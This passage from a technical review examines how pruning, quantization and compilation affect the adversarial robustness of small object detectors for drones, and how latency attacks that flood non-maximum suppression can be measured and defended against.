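| PwoA | 44.8 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 18.4 |

TwinRep trains each weight as the product of two numbers, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero before it removes them. Its robustness falls by only about one point as pruning rises from 50% to 90%, so structured pruning need not ruin robustness, at least on small images. Neither the benchmark's tables nor the HYDRA and HARP results include the 2:4 pattern. That pattern removes only half the weights, and good methods lose little robustness at 90%, so the loss is likely to be small.

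### The claim that sparsity helps

Guo and colleagues' main conclusion was more optimistic than their warning. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, moderately pruned networks were more robust than full ones, until the sparsity became too high. Their explanation starts from a guarantee for a single image:

γ = ( g_y(x) − g_k(x) ) / L

Here g_y is the score of the predicted class, g_k is the score of its closest rival, and L is the fastest rate at which their difference can change near the image x. No change to the image smaller than γ can alter the predicted class. Guo and colleagues prove that randomly removing weights lowers an upper limit on L. This doesn't guarantee a larger γ, because L itself may not fall, fine-tuning changes the remaining weights, and pruning can also shrink the score difference in the numerator.

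The tests used the FGSM, randomized FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Carlini–Wagner is a strong test of robustness to L2 perturbations, so the gains may be real. But the networks had no adversarial training, so their robustness was already low, and a moderate relative gain still leaves such networks defenceless at ε = 8/255.

Tests with stronger attacks give little evidence that pruning generally improves robustness. For five methods that prune after training, Piras and colleagues list the AutoAttack accuracy of the full networks as well as the pruned ones. On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy in nine of ten cases and raised it by one point in the other. On SVHN, it raised accuracy in four of eight cases, by up to 3.3 points. These gains could come from extra training rather than sparsity, because pruning after training usually includes many more rounds of adversarial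 training. A fair test would give the full network the same extra training.

Robustness after pruning seems to depend more on which weights remain than on how many. Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA's scores to remove half the weights of an ordinary VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy, and left the other half unchanged. The pruned network was 43.5% accurate under PGD. This gain came from selecting weights while the network was under attack, so it is not evidence for removing weights by magnitude.

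### What could differ in a detector

HYDRA, HARP and all the methods in the benchmark were tested on classifiers. Lin and colleagues pruned a drone detector, but they report its accuracy on clean images. Making such a detector robust would require replacing the classification loss with the detection loss and using an attack that targets the scores of real objects.

Small objects are the main concern. An importance score reflects a weight's effect on the average loss. A car 34 pixels long covers about 4 × 2 of the 6,400 cells in a stride-8 grid, so a channel that responds mainly to such cars may affect the average very little. Adversarial scoring could make this worse, because even Li and colleagues' robust detectors do poorly on small objects under attack, so there is little small-object performance left to lose. Pruning could then remove those channels, and the overall mAP50 would barely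 change if most test objects were large. Developers should check AP separately for each object size, on clean and attacked images, after every round of pruning.

A detector's layers also depend on one another more than a simple classifier's do. The neck combines channels from several depths of the backbone, so removing one backbone channel can affect the grids for both small and large objects. Nano models also have very thin early layers. The first layer of YOLOv8n has only 432 weights, and pruning 90% of every layer would leave 43 of them to process every pixel, so a method that sets a separate pruning rate for each layer seems essential.

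MobileNet-V2's results suggest that a nano model has little spare capacity to prune. It may be better to prune a large robust detector, which would also avoid the need for a robust nano backbone. But reducing Li and colleagues' robust detectors to YOLO26n's operation count at the same input size would require removing 95 to 97% of their operations through structured pruning, more than the benchmark tried even on CIFAR-10.

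## Combining adversarial training, pruning and quantization

A developer who prunes a large robust detector would normally still convert it to INT8 or FP16 before putting it on a drone. Each step changes the network that the previous step produced and can disturb the weights or activation ranges on which that network's robustness depends, so adding the known losses of robustness from pruning and quantization doesn't give the total. Nearly all the evidence on such combinations comes from image classifiers.

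### Why the losses don't simply add up

Adversarial training adjusts the weights so that the small shifts an attack causes partly cancel out inside the network. Pruning removes some of the weights that produce this cancellation, fine-tuning readjusts the rest, and quantization then rounds every remaining weight.

Pruning also changes the activation ranges that quantization relies on. Suppose a developer calibrated a layer before pruning, so that its integers cover values up to 6.35 in steps of 0.05. If the largest activation after pruning is 3.2, about half of the range goes unused and the rounding is about twice as coarse as necessary. If the largest activation is 9, the software clips it to 6.35. An attack can also push activations beyond the range measured on clean images.

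*Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (Harma, Chakraborty et al., 2024) proves that the order of pruning and quantization can matter. The proof covers magnitude pruning and quantization that takes its scale from the largest value in a block. If pruning comes first, the combined error is at most the sum of the two separate errors, because removing small weights leaves the largest weight, and therefore the scale, unchanged.

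If quantization comes before pruning, the combined error can be larger than the sum of the errors each causes separately. For example, suppose the quantization step is 0.1 and pruning has to remove one of two weights, 0.34 and 0.26. Rounding alone causes an error of 0.04 in each weight, and pruning alone removes the smaller weight, causing an error of 0.26, so the sum is 0.34. But after rounding, both weights are 0.3, so pruning may remove the one that was originally larger. The total error is then 0.34 from the removed weight plus 0.04 from rounding the other, or 0.38.

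Even if pruning comes before quantization, errors can compound when a layer multiplies its weights by rounded activations. Harma and colleagues consider this a minor problem in convolutional networks, where quantization errors are fairly small. But they measured performance without attacks, and an error too small to affect clean images may still help an attacker.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why compression can harm robustness more than clean accuracy. A network is easy to compress when a few filters or directions in each layer hold most of that layer's weight, but those directions also amplify an attack the most. Suppose a layer multiplies changes in 100 directions by 0.1 each. If training concentrates the same total strength, measured as the sum of the squared multipliers, in four directions,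 the layer multiplies changes in each of those by 0.5, because 100 × 0.1² = 4 × 0.5². An attack along one of the four has five times the effect it had before.

In experiments on classifiers, Barsbey and colleagues found that more compressible networks were less robust, even with adversarial training. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and another with an added penalty that made its filters easier to prune. The second lost less accuracy as pruning increased, but its robust accuracy never reached that of the unpruned first network. They suggest combining moderate pruning with quantization or distillation, although their experiments cover only pruning and low-rank approximation, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of smaller ones.

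### Which step should come first

Of the 26 robust pruning methods that Piras and colleagues list, 15 prune after training, six before and five during. The most common approach is therefore to train a large network robustly, prune it, fine-tune it and finally quantize it. HYDRA and HARP follow these steps through fine-tuning and preserve much of the large network's robustness. Piras and colleagues also cite comparisons in which pruning in one step worked about as well as pruning over several rounds, so a developer can probably skip the extra training.

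Fine-tuning needs as much care as pruning, because Barsbey and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pruned network can make it more vulnerable, and that robust accuracy deteriorates much faster than clean accuracy.

The opposite order is to compress the network first and then train it for robustness. *Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Compressed Neural Networks* (2024), from the University of Copenhagen, reports that compressed models fine-tuned this way became about as robust as adversarially trained models. This saves computation because the large network never needs adversarial training. But it may fail at extreme compression. Sehwag and colleagues found that a highly sparse network trained from scratch was far less robust than one pruned with HYDRA. Adversarially training an off-the-shelf nano detector is similar, since the network is already small when robust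 training begins.

Whether to prune or quantize first probably depends on how severe each step is. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, argue that the milder step should come first. They tested language models, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. When they pruned 5% of a language model's weights, the order changed its perplexity, an error measure, by only 0.001 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, where quantization was the harsher step, quantizing first made perplexity almost 50 points worse than pruning first. Order mattered more in the vision models than in most of the language tests.

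By this rule, a developer who removes half of a detector's filters and uses INT8 should quantize first, because INT8 is usually the milder step. Harma and colleagues' proof supports pruning first, but it doesn't cover methods such as HYDRA, which can remove the largest weight in a block. One compromise is to simulate INT8 during pruning and fine-tuning, then convert the detector at the end. Neither group tested its networks under attack, so it is unclear which order preserves robustness best.

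### ATMC: optimizing all three together

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, introduced adversarially trained model compression (ATMC), one of the first methods to combine adversarial training, pruning and quantization in a single optimization. This removes the need to choose an order for the three steps. ATMC minimizes the same loss as ordinary adversarial training but places two limits on the weights.

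The first limit is on size. ATMC writes each layer's weight matrix as W = UV + C and allows at most k nonzero numbers in all these matrices together:

Σ over layers of ( ‖U‖₀ + ‖V‖₀ + ‖C‖₀ ) ≤ k

Here ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries. The product UV can represent a large matrix with few numbers, and C corrects individual entries. A second constraint limits precision by allowing each of the three matrices at most 2ᵇ different nonzero values, or 256 when b = 8. Training sets these values, which need not be evenly spaced.

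It is hard to satisfy both limits in a single update, so ATMC keeps two copies of the weights and pulls them together:

1. Attack a batch of images with several PGD steps.
2. Update the first copy to reduce the loss on those images and its distance from the second copy, then keep only its k largest entries.
3. Set the second copy by grouping the weights into zero and at most 2ᵇ other values per matrix.
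4. Record the remaining difference between the copies, which increases the pull between them in the next round.

Gui and colleagues tested ATMC on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using networks with up to 21 million parameters. On the three colour datasets, they trained and tested with seven-step PGD at ε = 4. They compared ATMC with ordinary pruning and with methods that adversarially train a network, compress it, then adversarially fine-tune it.

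Ordinary pruning kept clean accuracy high but left the networks much less robust. ATMC balanced accuracy, robustness and size better than the step-by-step methods, and came close to the robustness of an uncompressed, adversarially trained network. It also outperformed a method that combined adversarial training and pruning in one optimization, especially at the smallest sizes. At the same sparsity, the 8-bit version was about four times smaller than the 32-bit version and still performed competitively.

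These results make a good case for joint training, but ATMC doesn't produce a fast INT8 model. It quantizes only the weights, not the activations, and its unevenly spaced values don't suit ordinary integer arithmetic. Its size measure counts the bits in the nonzero weights and the table of values, but not the storage for the weights' positions. For ResNet-34, keeping 5% of the weights at 8 bits would count as an 80-fold reduction in size, but the network might run no faster on a Jetson board.

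Gui and colleagues suggest removing whole channels if speed is the aim. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes another joint method in which filter pruning performed worst and irregular pruning best, so the faster version might also be less robust. The step-by-step methods in the ATMC comparison predate HYDRA and HARP, so a new comparison would need to include these stronger methods and evaluate with AutoAttack.

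### Joint methods since 2025

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) presents CACTUS, which trains a network for certified robustness and compression together. Certified robustness means a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given image within ε can alter the network's answer. During training, CACTUS accounts for both changes to the image and changes to the network from pruning or quantization. The paper reports that compressed networks kept the accuracy and certified robustness of the uncompressed baselines across several datasets and compression ratios. A guarantee would remove the concern about gradient masking, but certified training has mostly succeeded on small classifiers, and a detector has far more outputs to guarantee.

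QADT-R, the 2025 patch defence that varies the precision during training, combines robustness with quantization but doesn't prune. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) adds hardware faults, varying pruning, adversarial training and the number of stuck weights, whose stored bits can no longer change. By its own account, it is the first study of these three factors together in convolutional networks. Such faults matter for a drone that flies for years on the same memory chip.

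### Pruning, distillation and quantization side by side

In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) compared filter pruning, ordinary distillation from a larger network, and 8-bit post-training quantization on ResNet classifiers. They trained the classifiers on Office-31, which contains photographs of 31 kinds of office objects from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They did not use adversarial training on any of the networks.

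The table compares networks with 11.2 million parameters, and its values are percentages. "New source" is the average accuracy when training and test images came from different sources. The other columns are for networks trained and tested on Amazon images. The PGD attack used ε = 0.004 (about 1/255). The noise attack adds black and white pixels.

| Network | Clean | New source | PGD | Noise attack |
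|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, uncompressed | 89.3 | 68.8 | 1.8 | 31.7 |
| Pruned from ResNet-34 | 85.4 | 62.7 | 32.4 | 40.9 |
| Pruned from ResNet-50 | 87.9 | 61.8 | 0.4 | 40.6 |
| Pruned from ResNet-101 | 86.1 | 51.0 | 17.4 | 27.4 |
| Pruned from ResNet-152 | 82.6 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Distilled from ResNet-34 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 61.9 | 61.6 |
| Distilled from ResNet-50 | 90.4 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 49.1 |
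| Distilled from ResNet-152 | 90.0 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-18, quantized | 88.3 | – | – | 44.8 |

Distillation clearly outperforms pruning at this size. Distilled networks keep their accuracy on images from a new source, while pruned networks lose more accuracy the larger the original network was. A drone flying over unfamiliar terrain faces a similar change, so this result may matter more in practice than the attacks do.

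The PGD results are harder to interpret because the training schedules differed. Shen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the uncompressed networks and those pruned from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the accuracy of all these networks collapsed under PGD. The networks pruned from ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 started at 0.001 and kept some accuracy. The learning rate may therefore explain more of the difference than pruning. The distilled networks were also trained with different settings. An attack of 1/255 is too weak to show whether they would withstand a stronger one.

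Shen and colleagues conclude that quantization is the most robust of the three. It lowered accuracy on images from new sources by only about 1.2%, which supports their conclusion for ordinary changes in input. The evidence for robustness to attacks is weak. Their software couldn't compute gradients through the quantized networks, and the quantized ResNet-18 scored 87.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack at both strengths, which suggests gradient masking. Under the stronger version of the noise attack, which needs no gradients, quantization raised accuracy for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but lowered it for the three other networks.

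### What changes when the model is compiled

Compiling a detector changes more than the number of bits. Training software normally follows a convolution with batch normalization, which rescales each channel. To save time, the compiler fuses the two by multiplying the rescaling into the convolution's weights:

w′ = w · γ / √(σ² + c)

Here γ is a learned factor, σ² is the channel's variance and c is a small constant. In exact arithmetic the output stays the same, but a channel with a large factor now has large weights. If the layer shares one scale, the largest weight sets the rounding step for every channel. If that weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and weights in a channel that ranges from −0.03 to 0.03 can take only seven values. Using a separate scale for each channel avoids this.

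The calibration images also matter. Activation ranges set from images taken on a sunny afternoon may clip or round activations differently at dusk, so two files compiled from the same weights but calibrated on different images can differ in robustness.

The training software and the drone can also resize frames differently. To shrink a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels across, one program may average each block of nine pixels while another keeps just one pixel from each block. Averaging blurs the fine details of a patch, whereas keeping one pixel may preserve or destroy them, depending on where they fall.

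Video compression also affects robustness, and its effect depends on whether it comes before or after the attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) tested a single-step attack on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 8.5% when JPEG compression came before the attack, but rose from 23.4% to 45.9% when compression came after it. On a drone, the camera captures a printed patch before compressing the frame, while someone who has broken into the drone can alter the frame after decoding. Tests should therefore add each attack at the point where the attacker would.

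The NMS settings determine which boxes the autopilot receives. Developers usually measure AP50 with a very low confidence threshold, but a drone may discard every box that scores below 0.25 or 0.5. As the ARMOR tests showed, a patch that barely changes AP can still push a car's score below such a threshold. Developers should therefore also measure recall at the drone's own threshold.

### Attacking the compiled model

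The compiled file usually provides no gradients, so the tester needs a copy in the training software that simulates its fused layers, scales and rounding. PGD can then attack this copy using the straight-through estimator. Before the attack, the tester should check that the copy and the compiled file give nearly the same boxes on clean images, or the attack will target the wrong network. The attack should lower the scores of real objects and use steps well below ε, since larger steps made AARD look robust when it wasn't.

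The tester also generates adversarial images on the full-precision model and runs them through the compiled model. These images can reveal a weakness that a direct query attack misses, as in Costa and Pinto's experiments.

The copy may imitate the compiled file badly, so a query attack on the file itself provides a check. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) tested quantized classifiers with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Some attacks succeeded at a high rate but needed larger changes to the image, which the paper takes as a sign of some robustness, though a better attack might need smaller changes. Query attacks are also slow. On a board that takes 25 ms per frame, 5,000 queries for each of 500 images would take more than 17 hours, so the tester may have to use a smaller sample.

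The last part of the test is to replay the attacked images on the drone's computer, with the same resizing and NMS as in flight. The tester has to save the images without further compression, unless the simulated attack includes compression. Canady, Zhou and colleagues ran a replay like this with adversarially trained detectors, including the small YOLOv3-tiny, in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*. They attacked PASCAL VOC images and ran the detectors on a desktop computer and a Jetson TX2, an older edge board.

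The detectors had similar mAP on both machines, but models that took 10 to 15 ms or 75 to 80 ms per image on the desktop took between 50 and 350 ms on the Jetson. Canady and colleagues didn't prune or quantize the detectors, so the similar mAP doesn't show that an INT8 version would match the original's mAP.

In the first version of their method, Canady and colleagues added four kinds of attacked images to the training set. This improved mAP under attack by 1 to 2 points for YOLOv3-tiny and by up to 17 points for the much larger YOLOv3. They suspect that the small model has too few weights to benefit. But they trained it for only 100 or 200 iterations, compared with 50,000 for YOLOv3, and its clean mAP was only 20 to 25%, so it may have been undertrained.

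### A hypothetical release table

Suppose a developer wants to run a small detector with 9.5 million parameters at 30 FPS. The numbers in this example are invented. Attacked AP50 is the lowest AP50 under gradient, transfer and query attacks at ε = 4, with new attacks generated for each version of the model. Latency is measured on the drone's computer, from camera frame to final boxes. The FP16 and INT8 files are both made from the fine-tuned model.

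| Version | Clean AP50 | Attacked AP50 | Size (MB) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, FP32 | 60 | 1 | 38 | 41 |
| Adversarial training, FP32 | 50 | 24 | 38 | 41 |
| 30% of filters removed, FP32 | 37 | 12 | 19 | 36 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, FP32 | 48 | 21 | 19 | 36 |
| Compiled in FP16 | 48 | 21 | 9 | 29 |
| Compiled in INT8 | 45 | 13 | 5 | 27 |

Removing filters halves AP50 under attack, but fine-tuning restores 9 of the 12 lost points. Pruning and fine-tuning together lower AP50 by 2 points on clean images and 3 under attack. INT8 quantization lowers it by 3 points on clean images but 8 under attack, so a developer who measured only clean AP50 would miss most of the loss.

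To find the cause of the loss, the developer returns one part of the INT8 model at a time to higher precision and attacks each version again. For example, if switching only the activations to FP16 raises attacked AP50 from 13 to 20, most of the loss comes from the activations. If calibration with more varied images raises the full INT8 model's score to 17, poorly chosen ranges caused about half of the loss. The developer could then keep the most sensitive layers in FP16.

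If the copy in the training software scored 20 but the drone scored 13 on the same attacked images, the developer would check the resizing and NMS settings first. If attacked AP50 rose sharply after conversion to INT8, the attack would probably be too weak. Differences of a point or so may be chance, so the developer should repeat the test with different calibration images and PGD starting points. A real release table would also need results for printed patches at several altitudes.

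In this example, the FP16 file is the better choice because it keeps all the robustness of the fine-tuned model and meets the 33.3 ms frame budget with about 4 ms to spare. INT8 would save only another 2 ms.

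## Attacks that slow the detector down

A latency attack alters an image so that the detector proposes thousands of objects that aren't there. NMS has to compare all of these proposals with one another, so a detector that finishes with 4 ms to spare on ordinary video can still run late. Much of the evidence comes from small YOLO models on Jetson boards, which is close to what a drone carries, but the images are everyday photographs and street scenes, not aerial video.

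### Why the time grows with the square

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses how the running time of each step of NMS on a GPU grows with the number of candidates, n. The time is proportional to n for filtering by confidence, n log n for sorting by score, and n² for both computing the IoU of every pair and deleting the duplicates. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs, while 24,000 form about 288 million. With few candidates, fixed overheads hide this growth, so NMS seems to take almost no time on ordinary images.

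The number of boxes that survive NMS affects its running time much less than the number of candidates does. In a test with synthetic boxes, NMS took about twice as long when every box survived as when all the boxes were identical, whereas adding candidates made it up to 20 times slower. Attacked images gave a similar result. With an IoU threshold of 0, about 550 boxes survived in the median image and processing took 200 ms. With a threshold of 1, all 24,381 survived and processing took 245 ms. An attacker therefore only needs to raise the phantom boxes' scores above the confidence threshold, without arranging the boxes to survive NMS.

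The detector's design limits how many candidate boxes an attack can create. For a 640 × 640 image, YOLOv5 can output up to 25,200 candidates because it predicts three boxes per grid cell. YOLOv8 predicts one per cell, so it can output only 8,400, and its maximum number of pairs to compare is about a ninth of YOLOv5's.

### From Daedalus to Overload

Daedalus, which Derui Wang and colleagues published in 2021, was the first of these attacks to exploit NMS. It was meant to ruin accuracy by producing many small false boxes that NMS couldn't merge. In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues aimed to slow the detector instead. They computed a single perturbation that adds phantom objects to many different images. It also preserves the real detections, so that the attack is harder to notice.

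Overload has a simpler objective than earlier attacks, which also tried to shrink the boxes and reduce their overlap, and so had to track the IoU of many pairs. Whether a box survives non-maximum suppression hardly affects the running time, so Overload only raises the confidence scores and steers the attack towards parts of the image where it has produced few boxes so far. Chen and colleagues measured about 1,500 candidates for Daedalus, up to 19,000 for Phantom Sponges and about 20,000 for Overload, but they caution that the three attacks had different goals and limits.

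Preserving the real detections makes it harder to overload non-maximum suppression (NMS) with candidate boxes. Phantom Sponges produced 19,000 candidates when the detector kept 18% of its original detections, but only 9,000 when it kept 77%. A strong latency attack therefore usually reduces accuracy too, and an operator may notice the false boxes before noticing the delay.

Overload took about three minutes to alter 16 images on a V100, a data-centre GPU. That is too slow for live video, so an attacker would need to prepare a perturbation in advance that works on many frames, and such perturbations are usually weaker.

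### Measured slowdowns

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 COCO images, using detectors compiled with TensorRT and run on a Jetson NX edge board. The median time for the network and NMS rose from 16.4 to 217.8 ms for YOLOv5s and from 11.5 to 128.9 ms for the smaller YOLOv5n. The attack produced more than 20,000 candidates in over 90% of the images for YOLOv5s, but in over 60% for YOLOv5n.

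In a longer test that processed the images one after another, YOLOv5s fell from 43.5 to 4.3 FPS. Altering only one image in four still reduced it to 12.3 FPS. The same attack increased processing time on an A100 from 16 to 54 ms per image, so a faster GPU reduces the slowdown but doesn't eliminate it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Overload on two other Jetson boards in *Can't Slow me Down*, with YOLOv8s among the detectors. The table combines both sets of measurements and converts time per frame into the distance a drone covers at 20 metres per second. The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues' longer test.

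| Board | Detector | Clean (ms) | Attacked (ms) | Distance, clean (m) | Distance, attacked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | YOLOv5n | 20 | 135 | 0.40 | 2.70 |
| Jetson NX | YOLOv5s | 23 | 230 | 0.46 | 4.60 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv5s | 19.2 | 87.7 | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8s | 18.2 | 21.7 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Xavier NX | YOLOv5s | 30.8 | 418.5 | 0.62 | 8.37 |
| Xavier NX | YOLOv8s | 42.2 | 45.7 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

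Under attack, YOLOv5s misses the 33.3 ms frame budget on every board, but YOLOv8s slows by only 3.5 ms, probably because it has a lower limit on candidates. On the Orin NX, a ninth of the extra time for YOLOv5s would be 7.6 ms, which is still more than the 3.5 ms measured for YOLOv8s. A drone maker who still uses YOLOv5 could therefore remove most of the risk by moving to a newer generation.

The delay can also build up. If 30 frames arrive per second and the detector handles 13, 17 frames are waiting after one second. If the software processes them in order, it finishes the last one 1.3 seconds after the camera took it, and the drone has flown 26 metres in that time. Discarding all but the newest frame prevents the backlog.

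Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025, *Latency NMS Attacks*) found that published attacks had very limited effects in realistic deployments, and they doubt that these attacks matter in practice. A survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*) describes the tests in more detail. The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. The Overload attack did transfer to INT8 versions, so quantization alone wouldn't stop it.

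Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded that when NMS runs on a GPU, an attack can't produce enough candidates to exceed time limits of 100 to 500 ms. Those limits are far looser than a drone's limit of 33.3 ms. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the times of 230 and 418.5 ms in the table, although differences in the boards and NMS software may explain the discrepancy.

All the slowdowns in the table come from digitally altered images, which someone on the ground can't easily feed to a drone's detector. Gu, Gao and colleagues list two projector attacks on car cameras, with reported delays of 2.5 and 8.1 seconds, but a projector is unlikely to work against a drone 50 metres up in daylight. A backdoor could be more practical, because it can slow NMS only when an image contains its trigger, and that trigger might be a printed pattern. Researchers have so far tested this only digitally.

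### How many boxes fit in the frame budget

Wang and colleagues model the time for NMS as the sum of two parts, the IoU calculation and the transfer of boxes between the GPU and the CPU. Both have to fit into the time left after the network has run:

α n² / S + β n / B < T − T_net

Here n is the number of candidates, S is the GPU's speed at computing IoUs, and B is the transfer bandwidth. α and β are scaling factors, T is the frame budget, and T_net is the network's running time. On Jetson boards, the GPU's calculations came to dominate as n grew, while on desktop GPUs, which have many more cores, transfers dominated.

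To find the largest tolerable n, write a = α/S, b = β/B and R = T − T_net. The condition becomes:

a n² + b n − R < 0

This is an upward-opening parabola with one negative and one positive root, as long as some time remains (R > 0). Every number of boxes from zero up to the positive root meets the condition, so the limit is:

n_max = ( −b + √(b² + 4aR) ) / 2a

In the same notation, the formula printed in the paper is √(b² − 4aR) / 2a, which omits the −b and has the wrong sign in front of 4aR. With that sign, more spare time would lower the limit, and the square root would be of a negative number once 4aR exceeds b².

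For a worked example, assume a = 8 × 10⁻⁸ ms and b = 10⁻⁴ ms. The frame budget is 33.3 ms and the network takes 16.3 ms. Decoding, resizing and tracking, which the published condition leaves out, take another 10 ms. That leaves R = 7 ms for NMS:

b² + 4aR = 10⁻⁸ + 2.24 × 10⁻⁶ = 2.25 × 10⁻⁶

n_max = ( −0.0001 + 0.0015 ) / ( 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ ) = 8,750

As a check, 8,750 boxes need 6.1 ms for the IoUs and 0.9 ms for the transfer, 7 ms in total. YOLOv8 would always stay within this limit because it can't output more than 8,400 candidates, but YOLOv5 could exceed it almost threefold. Without the 10 ms of other work, R would be 17 ms and the limit about 14,000 boxes. The limit grows more slowly than the available time because the IoU time grows with the square of the number of boxes.

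The assumed constants are realistic for moderate numbers of boxes. They predict 12.6 ms for 11,925 candidates, and in Chen and colleagues' tests, YOLOv5n took about 11 ms longer on an image with that many candidates than on a typical clean image. For 24,000 candidates, the constants predict only 48 ms, but YOLOv5s took about 200 ms longer. A single quadratic curve doesn't fit the whole range, perhaps because the largest pair tables strain the board's memory. Measuring NMS near the expected limit is therefore more reliable than extrapolating from smaller counts.

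### Training the detector against phantom objects

Wang and colleagues use adversarial training to keep the number of candidates low. Their method, Underload, builds on the observation that phantom objects appear more easily in the background than on real objects. It therefore concentrates the training attack on the background:

1. Alter the image in up to four PGD steps to increase the objectness loss, with ε = 1/255.
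2. Set the perturbation to zero inside a rectangle on each labelled object.
3. Update the weights to reduce the normal detection loss on the altered image.
4. Adjust the size of the rectangles between rounds, guided by the number of candidates the hardware can handle.

The objectness loss can replace the latency attack's own loss because the two have similar effects. Attacks using these two losses produced detector outputs with a cosine similarity of about 0.88 to 0.95, compared with 0 to 0.2 for an attack on the class loss. YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score, so the method uses its class scores instead. On VOC, robust accuracy was highest when the protected rectangles were about 0.9 times the size of the objects. Anyone reusing the method should replace the printed limit in step 4 with the corrected one.

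The trained detectors regained their speed. Wang and colleagues report that the frame rate under attack on the Orin NX rose from 13 to 43 FPS. At 20 metres per second, this shortens the distance flown per frame from 1.54 to 0.47 metres, compared with 0.67 metres at 30 FPS. In the TensorRT tests, the trained YOLOv5s took 19.9 ms under attack and 20.0 ms on clean images.

The next table gives mAP50 for ordinary and Underload training on COCO and on BDD, a driving dataset with many small vehicles and pedestrians. The attack is Overload.

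| Detector | Data | Ordinary, clean | Underload, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Underload, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | COCO | 36.5 | 25.8 | 4.1 | 18.7 |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| YOLOv8s | COCO | 57.7 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 42.0 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | BDD | 30.4 | 18.3 | 0.4 | 16.8 |
| YOLOv5s | BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s | BDD | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

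Clean accuracy falls by 8 to 12 points on COCO and by 12 to 16 on BDD, whose small objects are closer to what a drone films. YOLOv8s loses more on COCO than YOLOv5s despite having more parameters, so capacity doesn't explain the pattern. Attacking only the background helps most on VOC, where YOLOv5s lost 4.4 points of clean mAP50, compared with 15.6 under the older MTD method. On COCO, Underload beats MTD by only 0.2 to 2.2 points under the Overload attack, so most of the protection there seems to come from adversarial training in general.

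The training budget of 1/255 allows a total L2 change of only about 4.3 for a 640 × 640 image with colour values from 0 to 1. The test attacks had an L2 norm of 70, which corresponds to a typical change of 16/255 per colour value. Surprisingly, training on such faint attacks protects against much stronger ones. This may be partly because flooding NMS takes a fairly large change. At an L2 norm of 20, Overload lowered the ordinary YOLOv5s on VOC only from 73.3 to 66.1.

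A stronger attack may also have been possible. Chen and colleagues report about 20,000 candidates and an mAP50 near zero at an L2 norm of just 15, though on different images. In their survey, Gu, Gao and colleagues found no defence tested against an adaptive latency attack, so the restored speeds would probably be lower under one.

A detector trained with Underload could run on time and still be vulnerable to evasion, such as a patch on a vehicle's roof that hides it from the detector. Underload teaches the detector to keep background scores low when an attacker tries to raise them. An attacker hiding a car instead lowers the scores on the car itself, an area that the attack used in training largely leaves alone. Wang and colleagues tested three latency attacks, but no patches or other attempts to hide objects.

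### Caps and time limits

Capping the number of boxes is simpler than retraining, but the cap must be applied before NMS to save time. Gu, Gao and colleagues explain that the Ultralytics software has two caps. One limits NMS to 30,000 candidates, but it never takes effect because YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 produce fewer. The other keeps at most 300 detections after NMS, when the slow comparisons are already done. Lowering the second cap from 300 to 10 reduced the output under four attacks from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, but this doesn't show that NMS ran any faster.

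A lower cap before NMS would keep only the highest-scoring candidates. With the constants assumed above, comparing 1,000 boxes takes less than 0.2 ms. In the clean COCO images for which Chen and colleagues list counts, at most 234 candidates per image reached NMS, so a cap of 1,000 would seldom discard anything in such photographs. An aerial view of a crowd might need a higher cap. If the detector produced ten overlapping boxes for each of 200 people, a cap of 1,000 would remove half of the 2,000 candidates.

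The cap keeps frames on time, but the detector can still miss real objects. If an attack gives thousands of phantoms higher scores than a real car, the cap discards the car's boxes. Wang and colleagues also object that no single cap suits every application. Still, if the car will be missed either way, it is usually better for the frame to arrive on time. Gu, Gao and colleagues note that nobody has measured NMS time under attack for different caps, though this would be an easy experiment.

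A time limit stops NMS after a fixed period, however many boxes there are. Chen and colleagues point out that developers must choose a new limit for each type of hardware, and that when software processes images in batches, one slow image can make it skip the others. On a drone that processes one frame at a time, a timeout can leave the tracker with no boxes for that frame. If the attack continues, the tracker loses its target, as it would if the attack had hidden the object. A time limit is therefore useful as a backup to a cap on the number of boxes, but not as a replacement for it.

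### Detectors without NMS

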